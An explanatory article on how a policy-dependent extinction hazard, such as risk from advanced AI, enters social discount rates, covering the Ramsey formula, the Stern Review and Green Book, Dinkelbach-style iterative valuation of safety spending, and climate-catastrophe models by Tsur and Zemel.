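# Discount rates when AI safety policy changes the risk of extinction

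## Why does the chance of extinction appear in a discount rate?

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments use it to compare things that happen at different dates, such as the price of a flood barrier this year and the damage it will prevent over the next sixty. The discount rate is the percentage by which the weight falls for each year of delay. A benefit of £100 in thirty years counts as about £36 today at a rate of 3.5% a year, and about £74 at 1%. If the same benefit arrives in a hundred years, it counts as roughly £3 or £37, so the choice of rate can determine whether a project with distant effects looks worthwhile.

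Economists discount future benefits partly because humanity may go extinct before receiving them. If each year carries some chance of extinction, later benefits are less likely to reach anyone, so they are worth less. For most public decisions, this adds a small constant to the discount rate. But some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and governments and AI companies can spend money or accept delay to make that less likely. The standard theory treats the risk as fixed, so it cannot account for choices that change it.

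### Discounting wellbeing and discounting money

The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the rate at which future wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. It does not include the risk of extinction. A planner who sets ρ at 1% a year values a good year of life in 2126 at about 37% of an equally good year in 2026, even if she is certain that people will still exist in 2126.

Whether ρ should be above zero is an old moral dispute. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving founded this branch of economics, thought a positive ρ ethically indefensible. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, made much the same argument to a recent British government review of discounting, saying that any positive value favours the living over those who come later. That review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), kept ρ at 0.5%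 but conceded that good evidence on what society prefers is scarce. Observed behaviour does not settle the matter either. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at an average of about 33% a year, whereas macroeconomic models typically use about 5%.

Money needs a further adjustment, because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists usually let the value of one more unit of consumption fall with the level of consumption c as c^(−η). The exponent η is the elasticity of marginal utility. With η = 1, a person who becomes twice as rich gets half as much from the next pound; with η = 2, a quarter as much. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra pound therefore falls by ηg a year through growing wealth and by another ρ through delay:

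consumption discount rate = ρ + ηg

This is the Ramsey formula. With ρ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth (g) at 2%, it gives a discount rate of 2.5% a year. The ηg term is included because later people will probably be richer, so it drops out when the planner weighs wellbeing itself. Extinction ends wellbeing, not just income, so the derivation below starts from ρ alone.

### From a yearly risk to a discount rate

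The hazard rate h is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 1% every year, today's chance that the catastrophe will happen in 2150 is less than 1%, because it might happen before then.

The survival probability S(t) is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by date t. Over a short stretch of time dt, a fraction h·dt of the surviving futures ends, so

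S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h·dt)

A quantity that shrinks at a constant proportional rate decays exponentially, so with S(0) = 1 we get S(t) = e^(−ht). If the hazard varies from year to year, the accumulated hazard (the sum of the yearly hazards up to date t) replaces ht.

People more often state extinction risk as a probability over a century, which the same formula converts to an annual hazard rate. If the chance of extinction within 100 years is 20%, the chance of survival is 0.8 = e^(−100h), so h = −ln(0.8)/100, or about 0.22% a year. Dividing 20% by 100 gives 0.20%, which is slightly too low because each later year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived to that year. The conversion also assumes that the hazard is constant over the century, which the 20% figure does not support.

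Now let u(t) be flow utility, which is wellbeing per year on a scale where extinction counts as zero. Take a single future date t. With probability S(t) there are people alive and wellbeing is u(t). With probability 1 − S(t) there is nobody, and the contribution is zero. Expected wellbeing at that date is therefore e^(−ht) × u(t). A planner who also discounts for delay multiplies by e^(−ρt), and since multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, the combined weight is e^(−(ρ+h)t). Summing over all dates gives the continuation value V, the expected discounted wellbeing of the whole future:

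V = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(ρ+h)t) u(t) dt

So the planner behaves exactly as if there were no risk and her discount rate were ρ + h. If flow utility stays constant, the integral comes to

V = u/(ρ + h)

Growiec and Prettner derive the same result in another way, which helps show where the discounting comes from. They set ρ to zero, so nobody in the model is impatient, and add up wellbeing across scenarios, one for each year in which extinction might occur. Wellbeing in year t counts in every scenario where extinction comes in year t or later, and the probabilities of those scenarios sum to (1 − h)^t, the year-by-year version of e^(−ht). This steady yearly discount comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. They also work out that if everyone knew the date, extinction would add nothing to the discount rate, because years before the date would lose no weight on its account and years after it would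 contribute nothing.

The less a planner discounts for mere delay, the more her valuation of the future depends on her estimate of h. If ρ is zero and h is 0.22%, V is about 450 times one year's wellbeing, and civilization's expected lifespan is also about 450 years. If h were also zero, V would be infinite. If ρ is 1%, V is 100 times one year's wellbeing without the hazard and about 82 times with h at 0.22%.

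The discount rate for money, unlike the rate for wellbeing, includes the growth term ηg, which makes it ρ + h + ηg. *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy* (Tsur and Zemel, 2008) uses this form for the risk of an abrupt climate disaster.

In these formulas, ρ is a judgement about how much later people matter, while h is a forecast that news about asteroids or AI can change without changing anybody's values. A planner with ρ = 0 cares as much about people in 2126 as about people today, but she still discounts because she is unsure that the people of 2126 will exist. Strictly, her calculation uses her belief about h. As Growiec and Prettner point out, extinction has never happened and can happen only once, so any such belief is speculative.

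### One person's death and everyone's

Economists first worked out this mathematics for individuals. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), Menahem Yaari studied how someone who does not know when he will die should spread his spending over time. Such a person weights the utility of each future year by his chance of being alive then, so his yearly risk of death adds to his discount rate just as h does above. Olivier Blanchard simplified the model in 1985 by assuming the same death rate at every age, which economists call "perpetual youth".

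Growiec and Prettner explain why a government would usually be wrong to discount by the ordinary death rate. In their model, which extends Blanchard's, each person faces a yearly chance m of dying while others survive and a yearly chance h of dying with everyone else. Someone who cares only about himself treats the two risks alike and multiplies the value of each further year by (1 − m)(1 − h). With m at 1% and h at 0.1%, he discounts at about 1.1% a year.

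A person who cares equally about all his descendants has a lower discount rate, because births offset deaths. If births at a rate b just replace deaths, then (1 + b)(1 − m) = 1, the yearly factor becomes 1 − h, and his discount rate drops from 1.1% to 0.1%. The risk of his own death drops out because somebody else will be there to consume in his place. No birth can make up for extinction, so h stays in full. A planner who adds up the wellbeing of the entire population gets the same long-run rate.

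The result changes somewhat with the assumptions, but h enters the discount rate in full in every version. If the population grows, a planner who values total wellbeing discounts at less than h, and if it grows faster than h, the sum of wellbeing becomes infinite unless she has another reason to discount. A planner who values average wellbeing discounts at h however the population changes. Growiec and Prettner also try a "selfish gene" version, in which a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. Children then only partly replace their parents, and part of m returns to the discount rate.

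The cancellation assumes that a newcomer's consumption fully makes up for that of the person who died. Many people would reject this assumption because they think no birth makes up for a death. Their objection is a reason to count deaths as a harm in their own right, but it is not a reason to care less about whoever is alive in 2126, so it does not justify putting m back into a social discount rate.

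### The Stern Review and the Green Book

The best-known use of an extinction hazard in public policy is in the *Stern Review* of 2006, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The *Stern Review* found no good ethical reason to discount future people's wellbeing, except that those people might never exist. For that possibility, it set a rate of 0.1% a year. Economists generally record this rate as Stern's ρ, but if pure time preference (ρ) is separated from the extinction hazard (h), his ρ is zero and his h is 0.1%. Together with η = 1 and growth of about 1.3%, this gave a consumption discount rate of 1.4%, which was low enough to support deep and early cuts in emissions. Other economists argued for years over whether it was too low.

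A hazard of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. Tsur and Zemel give the usual example of such a hazard, a devastating meteorite, but 0.1% is much too high for natural dangers alone. *Homo sapiens* has existed for around 300,000 years, and at that hazard the chance of lasting so long would be e^(−300), which is effectively zero. If the figure is anywhere near right, it must mostly reflect dangers that people have created. People can do something about those dangers, yet in the *Review* the 0.1% stays the same whatever governments decide.

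The British Treasury includes an allowance for catastrophe in *The Green Book* (2013), the manual that officials use to appraise public projects. For many years the Treasury added a term L to the Ramsey formula, with ρ at 0.5%, η at 1, growth at 2% and L at 1%, for a total of 3.5%. L covers more than the extinction hazard h, which would be startlingly high at 1% a year, leaving humanity only a 37% chance of surviving the century. The February 2026 version of HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives the example of disruption from natural disasters unconnected with the project, and adds a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. Freeman and Groom describe L as a mixture of existential risk, mortality risk and the risk of obsolescence, in unspecified amounts, so nobody can derive h from it.

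Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1% but redefining it as a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of most projects to pay off best when the country is already doing well and extra money matters least. They would remove individual mortality from the discount rate and have officials account for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits. They would also add a separate term for economic disasters. The prospect of rare disasters lowers the risk-free rate by half a percentage point, because savings become more valuable if a disaster leaves survivors in poverty. The risk of extinction raises the rate, because savings are worthless if no one survives to use them. A single allowance for "catastrophic risk" therefore combines two effects that move the rate in opposite directions.

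The Treasury revised the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), Freeman's employer, the headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The new rate equals Freeman and Groom's total of a risk-free 2% plus the 1% premium, but this does not prove that ministers also adopted the new meaning of the 1%. If they did, the standard British rate no longer includes a component for human extinction.

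### When the policy changes the hazard

In all of these cases the hazard h is fixed before the analysis begins. That is reasonable for most decisions. A new hospital does not alter the chance that humanity survives the century, so officials can use the same h with or without it. But the benefit of a measure to make AI safer is a lower h. The hazard then affects both the benefit and the discount rate, and a careless analyst may count it twice.

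Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk discount the future more heavily, which makes long-term investments less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction. This is the paradox in their paper's title. They make an exception for interventions that people believe will actually lower the risk, and give AI safety research and a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities as possible examples. Lowering the risk is the whole purpose of AI safety policy, so the exception leaves open what discount rate a government should use to judge a policy that would change that rate.

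## If safety policy changes the discount rate, is the calculation circular?

To decide how much to spend on safety, a government needs to know how much the future is worth. That value depends on the discount rate, which includes the hazard, and the hazard depends on safety spending. So the government seems to need the answer before it can do the calculation. Economists call such a hazard endogenous, because choices inside the model determine it.

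Many ordinary problems involve two quantities that depend on each other. The price of wheat depends on how much farmers grow, and how much they grow depends on the price, but there is usually one price at which they grow exactly as much as buyers want. With safety spending, we need a value of the future that justifies exactly the amount of spending that would produce that value. If there is exactly one such value, the problem has a definite answer.

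A fixed hazard avoids the circularity. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner weigh the economic growth that advanced AI could bring against the chance that it destroys humanity. To include background dangers such as asteroids and pandemics, they only need to add a constant to ρ. This works as long as society's decisions about AI don't affect those dangers. Growiec and Prettner concede that AI might raise or lower them, and that nobody can be sure beforehand which, but they think the risk from AI itself is several orders of magnitude larger.

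### One equation with one solution

Suppose society could consume y a year if it spent nothing on safety. It spends s, which leaves y − s to consume, for a flow utility of u(y − s). The hazard h(s) falls as s rises. For simplicity, assume that y and the available safety measures never change, so the best s is the same every year.

Over a short stretch of time dt, the planner enjoys u(y − s)·dt of wellbeing. With probability 1 − h(s)·dt she then still has a future ahead of her, worth V as before, which she discounts slightly for the delay:

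V = u(y − s)·dt + (1 − ρ·dt)(1 − h(s)·dt)·V

Multiplying out and dropping the negligible term in dt² gives ρV = u(y − s) − h(s)V. The term h(s)V is the expected loss per year, that is, the chance of catastrophe multiplied by everything it would destroy. Since the planner picks the best available s, the full equation is

ρV = max over s of [u(y − s) − h(s)V]

where "max over s" means the largest value that the bracket takes at any affordable level of spending.

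For a given s, solving for V gives u/(ρ + h), as in the previous section. A planner can therefore account for extinction by subtracting the expected loss hV from each year's wellbeing and discounting at ρ, or she can leave wellbeing unadjusted and discount at ρ + h. If she does both, she counts the hazard twice. With u = 1 and ρ and h both at 1%, the future is worth 50 years of wellbeing, but double counting would give only about 33.

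Plotting both sides of the equation against V shows that only one V solves it. The left side, ρV, is a straight line that starts at zero and rises. On the right, each level of spending has its own straight line, u(y − s) − h(s)V, which falls as V rises, or stays flat if that much spending removes the hazard completely. At each V the planner chooses the spending level whose line is highest. Since none of the lines rises, the right side never rises either. At V = 0 there is nothing to protect, so she spends nothing and the right side equals u(y), which is positive if life is worth living. The right side therefore starts above the left and never rises, while the left rises without limit, so they cross exactly once.

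The V at the crossing is also the highest value that any constant policy can achieve. There, no level of spending makes u − hV greater than ρV, so none makes u/(ρ + h) greater than V. The level that the planner chooses makes u/(ρ + h) equal to V.

The argument works only if ρ is above zero or some of the hazard would remain after any spending the planner could afford. If ρ were zero and the planner could buy perfect safety, the future would have infinite value and the two sides would never be equal.

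Mathematicians call this kind of problem fractional programming, which means making a ratio as large or as small as possible. *Fractional Programming* (Frenk and Schaible, 2004) surveys examples such as profit per unit of capital and the cost of a delivery route per unit of time. The usual technique is to replace the ratio with a difference, the numerator minus some multiple of the denominator, and find the multiple at which the best achievable difference is zero. That multiple is the best ratio. Here the numerator is u(y − s), the denominator is ρ + h(s), and the multiple is V. Frenk and Schaible prove, for the equivalent problem of minimizing a ratio, that only one multiple works if a best choice exists.

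A real economy grows and its dangers change, so V changes too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a planner who gives up consumption to make advancing technology safer. Their equation for V has one extra term, the rate at which V itself is changing:

ρV = u − hV + dV/dt

A guess at today's V determines how much the planner should spend today, and the guess and the spending together determine how fast V is changing. Each guess therefore implies a whole path of future spending and risk. The guess is consistent only if the expected discounted wellbeing along that path equals the guessed V. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that at least one guess meets this condition. A policy is optimal only if it gives the highest V attainable today, and each V leads to only one path, so there is only one optimal path (ignoring policy changes that last no time at all).

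### When to stop spending

If the hazard falls smoothly with spending, the planner should keep spending until one more unit does as much harm as good:

u′(y − s) = −h′(s)V

The left side is marginal utility, the wellbeing that people lose by giving up one more unit of consumption. On the right, h′(s) is the change in the hazard from spending that unit on safety. It is negative, so the minus sign turns it into a reduction in risk, which the planner values at V. Economists call this kind of equation a first-order condition.

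The discount rate appears here only inside V. This year's spending lowers this year's risk, so the reduction needs no discounting. The wellbeing that people enjoy later because they survived is already discounted in V.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a very similar condition to work out how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk of a single AI catastrophe. He puts the danger at the end of one period of about ten years. Spending before that date doesn't affect the value of the future after it, so he can take V as given and solve for spending. If the hazard continues for as long as civilization does, V depends on safety spending in every later year, and the planner has to find V and s together.

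### Three ways to value a permanent cut in risk

Suppose a safety measure permanently lowers the hazard from h to h − Δ and costs nothing. Three analysts estimate its benefit in years of present wellbeing.

One analyst treats h as fixed, as a standard appraisal does, and leaves out the survival gains. She finds no benefit because the safety policy does not raise anyone's consumption.

Another counts the survival gains but keeps the old discount rate. Before the measure, the future is worth V₀ = u/(ρ + h). He multiplies V₀ by the yearly reduction in risk, Δ, and discounts the resulting stream of benefits at ρ + h, which gives

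ΔV₀/(ρ + h)

The analyst who gets it right recomputes V with the lower hazard and subtracts the old value from the new one:

u/(ρ + h − Δ) − u/(ρ + h) = ΔV₀/(ρ + h − Δ)

The recomputed benefit is (ρ + h)/(ρ + h − Δ) times the benefit at the old rate. The table shows how this factor changes with the size of the cut, for u = 1 and an initial hazard of 1% a year.

| ρ | Cut in the hazard | Survival gains left out | Old discount rate | V recomputed | Correction factor |
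|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 percentage points | 0 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 1.005 |
| 1% | Half | 0 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 1.33 |
| 1% | All | 0 | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points | 0 | 0.826 | 0.834 | 1.009 |
| 0.1% | Half | 0 | 41.3 | 75.8 | 1.83 |
| 0.1% | All | 0 | 82.6 | 909 | 11 |

The correction approaches zero for very small cuts in the hazard. It becomes large when the measure removes most of the discount rate, which can only happen if the hazard makes up most of that rate. With ρ = 0.1% and a starting hazard of 1% a year, extinction risk is ten-elevenths of the original rate, so removing it leaves very little discounting. A 1% hazard is also very high. At 0.22% a year, or a 20% chance of extinction within a century, removing the whole hazard would give a correction factor of about 1.2 at ρ = 1% and 3.2 at ρ = 0.1%.

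The old-rate method underestimates the benefit because a lasting safety measure can save the same civilization more than once. Suppose it prevents a catastrophe in 2060 and another in 2110. People alive in 2150 owe their existence to both. The old-rate calculation includes the wellbeing of people whose existence depended on preventing exactly one catastrophe, but omits people whose existence depended on preventing two or more. When ρ and h are both 1% and the measure removes the hazard, futures saved once contribute 25, those saved twice 12.5, those saved three times 6.25, and so on, for a total of 50.

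As a shortcut, an analyst can value each year's reduction in risk at the old V₀ and discount at the new rate, or value it at the new V and discount at the old rate. Both methods correctly give 50 for removing the hazard in this example. Using the new V with the new rate gives 100, which counts the improvement twice.

In some decisions the correction makes no difference. If the measure costs k of wellbeing every year for as long as it lasts, its net benefit is

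(ΔV₀ − k)/(ρ + h − Δ)

With the old rate, the denominator is ρ + h instead. This changes the size of the answer but not its sign, so both methods approve the measure whenever ΔV₀ is greater than k. They can disagree when the measure requires a single up-front sacrifice. Suppose halving the hazard requires a sacrifice worth 15 years of present wellbeing. At ρ = 1%, an analyst using the old rate would value the benefit at 12.5 years and reject the measure. The benefit is really 16.7 years, so the sacrifice is worthwhile. The same error can lead the analyst to choose the wrong project when several compete for one budget.

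Growiec and Prettner describe the correct procedure in words: a society that believes an intervention will work can approve it and lower its estimate of the risk at the same time. Solving for V and s together is equivalent.

### How much should the planner spend?

The correction may matter more when the planner has to choose how much safety to buy. As an illustration, let s be the share of consumption that goes to safety, and suppose she maximizes

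V = (5 − s)/(ρ + 0.01e^(−50s))

The 5 means that a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a similar estimate for the United States in 2019. Subtracting s treats each 1% of consumption given up as an equal loss, which is reasonable when the shares are small. The hazard starts at 1% a year and halves each time spending rises by about 1.4% of consumption.

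That makes safety cheap, since spending 10% of consumption would remove more than 99% of the hazard. In Jones's baseline, spending can remove at most half of the total risk, and spending a whole year's GDP removes only half of that removable portion. So the percentages below are not estimates of what anybody should spend on AI safety.

In this example the first-order condition becomes 1 = 0.5e^(−50s)V, or

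s = ln(V/2)/50

With ρ = 1% and no safety spending, the value of the future, V, is 250 years of consumption. If the planner holds V there, she spends about 9.7% on safety. But that spending removes nearly all of the hazard and almost doubles V, so she should recompute V and choose again. Repeating these steps leads to a V of 487 years and spending of 11.0%.

| | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| V with no safety spending | 250 | 455 |
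| Best spending if V stays at that level | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| V after recomputing | 487 | 4,824 |
| Best spending after recomputing | 11.0% | 15.6% |

A planner who never recomputes V stops spending on safety too early, because she judges the last unit of spending by what the future was worth before her earlier spending made it safer.

At ρ = 0.1%, V grows more than tenfold, but the best level of spending rises by less than half because safety has steeply diminishing returns here. Spending 10.9% of consumption already cuts the hazard from 1% to about 0.004% a year, so even a much more valuable future does not justify many further cuts. Each doubling of V adds only another 1.4% of consumption. Spending would respond more strongly if, for example, the hazard were inversely proportional to spending, because the best s would then grow with the square root of V.

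Stopping early therefore leaves V only slightly below its maximum in this example, by about 0.1% at ρ = 1% and about 3% at ρ = 0.1%. The error in valuing the same spending can be far larger. At ρ = 0.1%, an analyst who keeps the old discount rate would estimate the net benefit of spending 10.9% at about 400 years of consumption, roughly a tenth of the correct figure of about 4,200.

### Finding the answer by repeated calculation

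The planner in this example used a standard algorithm. She held V fixed, found the best s, computed the V that this s would produce, and repeated. Dinkelbach published the procedure for ratios of this general kind in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967), and engineers still use it, for example to maximize the data a radio transmitter sends per unit of energy.

The procedure cannot overshoot, because each recomputed V is the value of a policy the planner could adopt and so never exceeds the value of the best policy. The values rise quickly towards the solution, going from 250 to 486.5 to 487.0 at ρ = 1%, and from 455 to 4,685 to 4,824 at ρ = 0.1%. *Distributed Adaptive Signal Fusion for Fractional Programs* (2023) identifies the procedure as a case of Newton's method, which follows a curve's tangent to get a better estimate of where the curve reaches zero. According to *Accelerated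 Dinkelbach method* (2025), the convergence is superlinear, meaning the error shrinks by a growing factor at each step.

A cruder method can cycle forever even when the equation has exactly one solution. Suppose u = 1, ρ and h are both 1%, and there is no choice of spending, so that ρV = 1 − 0.01V. The solution is V = 50. If an analyst instead guesses that V is 40, the right side equals 0.6, and dividing by ρ gives her 60. If she then puts 60 into the right side, she gets 40 again, so her guesses alternate between 40 and 60 and never reach 50.

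### When safety comes in large steps

The calculation so far assumes that each increase in spending reduces the hazard, but by less than the previous increase. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume diminishing returns, which they consider reasonable in principle and consistent with published estimates of the cost-effectiveness of reducing existential risk. If, in addition, the marginal utility of consumption does not rise with consumption, a level of spending that is better than all nearby levels is also better than every other level. The planner can then increase spending a little at a time and stop when the next increase is no longer worthwhile.

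But some safety measures may achieve nothing until they are nearly complete. A system for monitoring large AI training runs might be of little use while one major developer stays outside it. Spending can then have several local optima, levels that are better than slightly higher or lower ones but not necessarily the best overall. Frenk and Schaible note that several kinds of ratio problem have this difficulty.

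Suppose that flow utility is 5 − s, ρ is 1% and the initial hazard is 1%. A basic programme costs 2% of consumption and cuts the hazard to 0.2%. Further spending has no effect until the total reaches 11%, when a second system begins to work and the hazard falls to 0.17%. V is 415 with the basic programme alone and about 418 with both. A planner who starts from the basic programme and considers only small increases will see extra cost and no benefit, so she will stay there.

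Holding V fixed also leads her to the wrong choice. At the original V of 250, lowering the hazard by the last 0.03 percentage points is worth 0.075 a year, less than its cost of 0.09. Once the basic programme has raised V to 415, the same reduction is worth about 0.125, so she should buy it as well as the basic programme. Recomputing V raises her spending from 2% of consumption to 11%, so spending does not always change proportionally less than the value of safety.

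The equation for V still has only one solution, because the proof did not require the hazard to fall smoothly. If two levels of spending tie for best, they have the same V. But finding the best policy becomes harder. *Energy Efficiency in Secure Multi-Antenna Systems* (2015) explains that Dinkelbach's algorithm still reaches the best solution even without diminishing returns, provided that the user searches all the options at every step, not just nearby ones. A planner with a single budget can try every level of spending. If there are many safety measures that affect one another, there may be too many combinations to check, and no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently.

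## What did climate economists find when the hazard depended on policy?

Economists first worked on hazards that depend on policy while studying pollution. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper 1976) models a society that runs on nuclear power and accumulates radioactive waste. The waste does little harm until the stock passes a critical level, which is unknown and varies at random from one moment to the next. While the stock exceeds that level, wellbeing falls to zero. The planner minds the waste only because more of it makes a catastrophe more likely.

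Cropper found that such a society may have two pollution levels at which it could settle, one with low consumption and little waste and another with more of both. The level the planner should aim for depends on how much waste there is at the start. At high levels of pollution, each further unit of waste adds less to the chance of disaster than the one before, so a small clean-up achieves little even if a large one would be worthwhile. This is an early example of the problem with local optima that arises when safety comes in large steps.

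Catastrophes in this model are temporary, but Cropper also studied a permanent one, in which society uses up an irreplaceable resource without knowing how much of it exists. The probability that the resource has not yet run out depends on how much society has extracted. Cropper pointed out that this probability works like extra discounting, as the probability of survival does in Yaari's model of a person with an uncertain lifetime. Unlike Yaari's consumer, who cannot change his risk of death, Cropper's planner controls the hazard through the speed of extraction and could reduce it to zero by stopping.

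Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, examined an irreversible but avoidable catastrophe whose risk depends on the concentration of pollution. Two years later, Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied a catastrophe that happens when pollution passes a fixed but unknown threshold. Michielsen (2013), in *Environmental catastrophes under time-inconsistent preferences*, also uses this kind of risk. With such a threshold, society can remove the risk by keeping pollution from rising, because it has already survived today's level. If the hazard depends on the concentration instead, holding pollution steady leaves the hazard unchanged. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year would give a 37% chance of surviving another thousand years.

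### A discount rate that depends on emissions

*Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy* (Tsur and Zemel, 2009) models a growing economy that faces a hazard of this lasting kind. Burning fossil fuel adds to Q, the stock of greenhouse gases above its pre-industrial level, and natural processes remove a fraction δ of that stock each year. The hazard h(Q) is zero when Q is zero and increases with Q. A catastrophe cuts consumption to a fixed low level, from which it grows again at the old rate. An earlier version, *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 2007), sets wellbeing after the event to zero, which makes the mathematics the same as for extinction.

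Emissions therefore enter the discount rate for money:

ρ + h(Q) + ηg

The dispute over the *Stern Review* was about the right values of ρ, η and g. Climate policy changes the hazard, h(Q), but not ρ or η, and Tsur and Zemel assume that it does not change g either.

Including h(Q) has two opposite effects on the case for cutting emissions early. It raises the discount rate, which weakens the case because the benefits come late. But cutting emissions also lowers the hazard, which strengthens the case by making everything that comes later more likely to happen. An analysis that treats the hazard as fixed includes only the first effect, which favors delay.

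A formula in Karp (2009), *Sacrifice, discounting and climate policy*, gives an idea of how much such a person leaves out. Suppose that society can remove the hazard entirely by giving up an amount x of its wellbeing every year. The future is worth u/(ρ + h) with the hazard and (u − x)/ρ without it, so the most that society should give up is

x = u × h/(ρ + h)

With h at 0.5% and ρ at 1%, that is a third of all wellbeing.

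The formula also shows that ρ matters less when the date of the catastrophe is random, because the catastrophe could come soon, and even a high ρ barely discounts the near future. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, the catastrophe is on average 200 years away. If it were certain to happen in exactly 200 years, society should give up 13.5% of its wellbeing to prevent it when ρ is 1%, but only 0.25% when ρ is 3%, a 55-fold difference. With a random date, the figures are 33.3% and 14.3%, which differ by a factor of 2.3.

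### Why the market and the planner go to opposite extremes

In Tsur and Zemel's model, energy comes from fossil fuels or from clean sources such as wind and sunlight. Clean energy costs the same per unit however much the economy uses. The cheapest fossil fuel costs less, but each further unit costs more to extract. Firms therefore burn fossil fuel until the next unit would cost as much as clean energy, and meet any remaining demand from clean sources.

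Without regulation, economic growth raises energy demand until fossil fuel use reaches this limit at a finite date and stays there. The stock of greenhouse gases then approaches its highest possible level, and so does the hazard.

This happens even though households include the hazard in their discount rate and save accordingly. They disregard the effect of their own emissions on the hazard because that effect is tiny. In a world of eight billion identical people, someone who gives up fossil fuel bears the full cost but lowers the hazard by only one eight-billionth of what everyone could achieve together. Almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Tsur and Zemel call the hazard a public bad, the opposite of a public good, because nobody can escape it and one person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's.

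A planner who chooses emissions for everybody counts the whole benefit of cutting them. Tsur and Zemel prove that in a growing economy, she ends emissions completely at a finite date. Natural processes then remove the remaining greenhouse gases, and the hazard approaches zero. Her long-run discount rate is ρ + ηg, while households in the unregulated economy keep adding the maximum hazard to theirs. Because these households discount more, they save less, so the unregulated economy ends up with less capital and more risk.

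The planner's policy is so extreme because the economy grows. The supply of cheap fossil fuel is limited, so the money it can save is limited too. Suppose it can save at most $100 billion a year. That is 1% of output in a $10 trillion economy but only 0.1% in a $100 trillion economy. A richer society also has more to lose and would pay more to avoid a given risk, so eventually the saving is too small to justify any hazard.

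If the economy never grows, the saving from using fossil fuel does not shrink relative to income. In earlier work on such an economy, Tsur and Zemel found that the planner reduces emissions but keeps burning some of the cheapest fuel and accepts the resulting hazard.

### The tax on the hazard

Tsur and Zemel show that firms and households will follow the planner's path on their own if the government taxes emissions at a rate that always equals the harm one more unit of pollution does by raising the hazard. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they cause to others. The government does not need to correct anyone's discount rate, because households will discount less as the hazard falls.

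The size of the tax follows from the same reasoning as the rule for safety spending in the previous section. An extra unit of greenhouse gas raises this year's hazard by h′(Q), at an expected cost of h′(Q)V. It does the same in later years, but less and less, because the gas decays at the rate δ and the planner discounts at ρ + h. If the hazard and V are steady, these losses add up to h′(Q)V/(ρ + h + δ). Dividing by the marginal utility of consumption turns the loss of wellbeing into money:

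tax = h′(Q)V / [(ρ + h + δ)u′(c)]

The tax depends on how much emissions change the hazard. If the world faced a 1% yearly risk from meteorites and emissions had no effect on it, h′(Q) would be zero and so would the tax.

As people grow richer, u′(c) falls at the rate ηg. The numerator levels off because Tsur and Zemel assume that η is greater than 1, which means that wellbeing rises towards a ceiling as consumption grows, and V approaches a constant. Because the tax is this constant loss of wellbeing divided by a shrinking value of money, it rises at about ηg a year in the long run. With η at 2 and growth at 2%, the tax rises by 4% a year, twice as fast as the economy, and doubles roughly every 17 years.

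A tax that keeps rising must eventually exceed any fixed cost advantage. Suppose the cheapest fossil fuel costs $40 less per unit of energy than clean power, and the tax on that unit's emissions starts at $10. If the tax grows at 4% a year, it reaches $40 after about 35 years, and nobody burns fossil fuel from then on. If the economy grew at only 1% a year, the tax would rise more slowly and take 69 years to get there. In Tsur and Zemel's model, faster economic growth therefore ends emissions sooner, and so does a higher η. In a stationary economy the tax stops rising, so it may never offset the cheapest fuel's cost advantage.

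The tax rises at ηg because Tsur and Zemel's catastrophe reduces people to the same low consumption however rich they were before. Extinction would be similar in this respect. If the catastrophe instead destroyed a fixed share of consumption, the loss of wellbeing would shrink at (η − 1)g as people grew richer. The tax would then rise only at g and would still eventually overtake a fixed cost advantage, but later.

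Tsur and Zemel acknowledge that such a strong result must depend partly on how they built the model, and they single out two assumptions. The first is that the price of clean energy is constant. They note that this price could rise or fall somewhat without changing the main result, as long as it changes more slowly than the cost of fossil fuel. But if good sites for wind and solar power ran out and the price of clean energy kept rising, the cost of avoiding fossil fuel would have no upper limit. The second assumption is that growth continues at g whatever happens to emissions. If ending emissions slowed growth, the sacrifice would grow with the economy, and the argument that it becomes negligible would fail.

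The finite end date also depends on Tsur and Zemel's assumption that even the first unit of pollution above the pre-industrial level adds noticeably to the hazard. If the first units were almost harmless, the planner might let emissions shrink toward zero without ever stopping them. Everyone in the model knows the function h(Q), so the timing of the catastrophe is random but the danger at any given concentration is known.

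### When past emissions raise the hazard for good

In Tsur and Zemel's model the planner can undo past damage by waiting for greenhouse gases to decay. Karp and Tsur (2008), in *Time perspective and climate change policy*, look at a world where she cannot. The hazard changes according to

dh/dt = μ(a − h)(1 − w)

where w is the effort that people put into cutting emissions, from 0 (business as usual) to 1. With no effort, the hazard climbs towards a maximum a at a speed set by μ. Full effort stops the climb, but nothing brings the hazard back down. The authors chose this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple and partly to reflect how slowly the climate responds to lower emissions.

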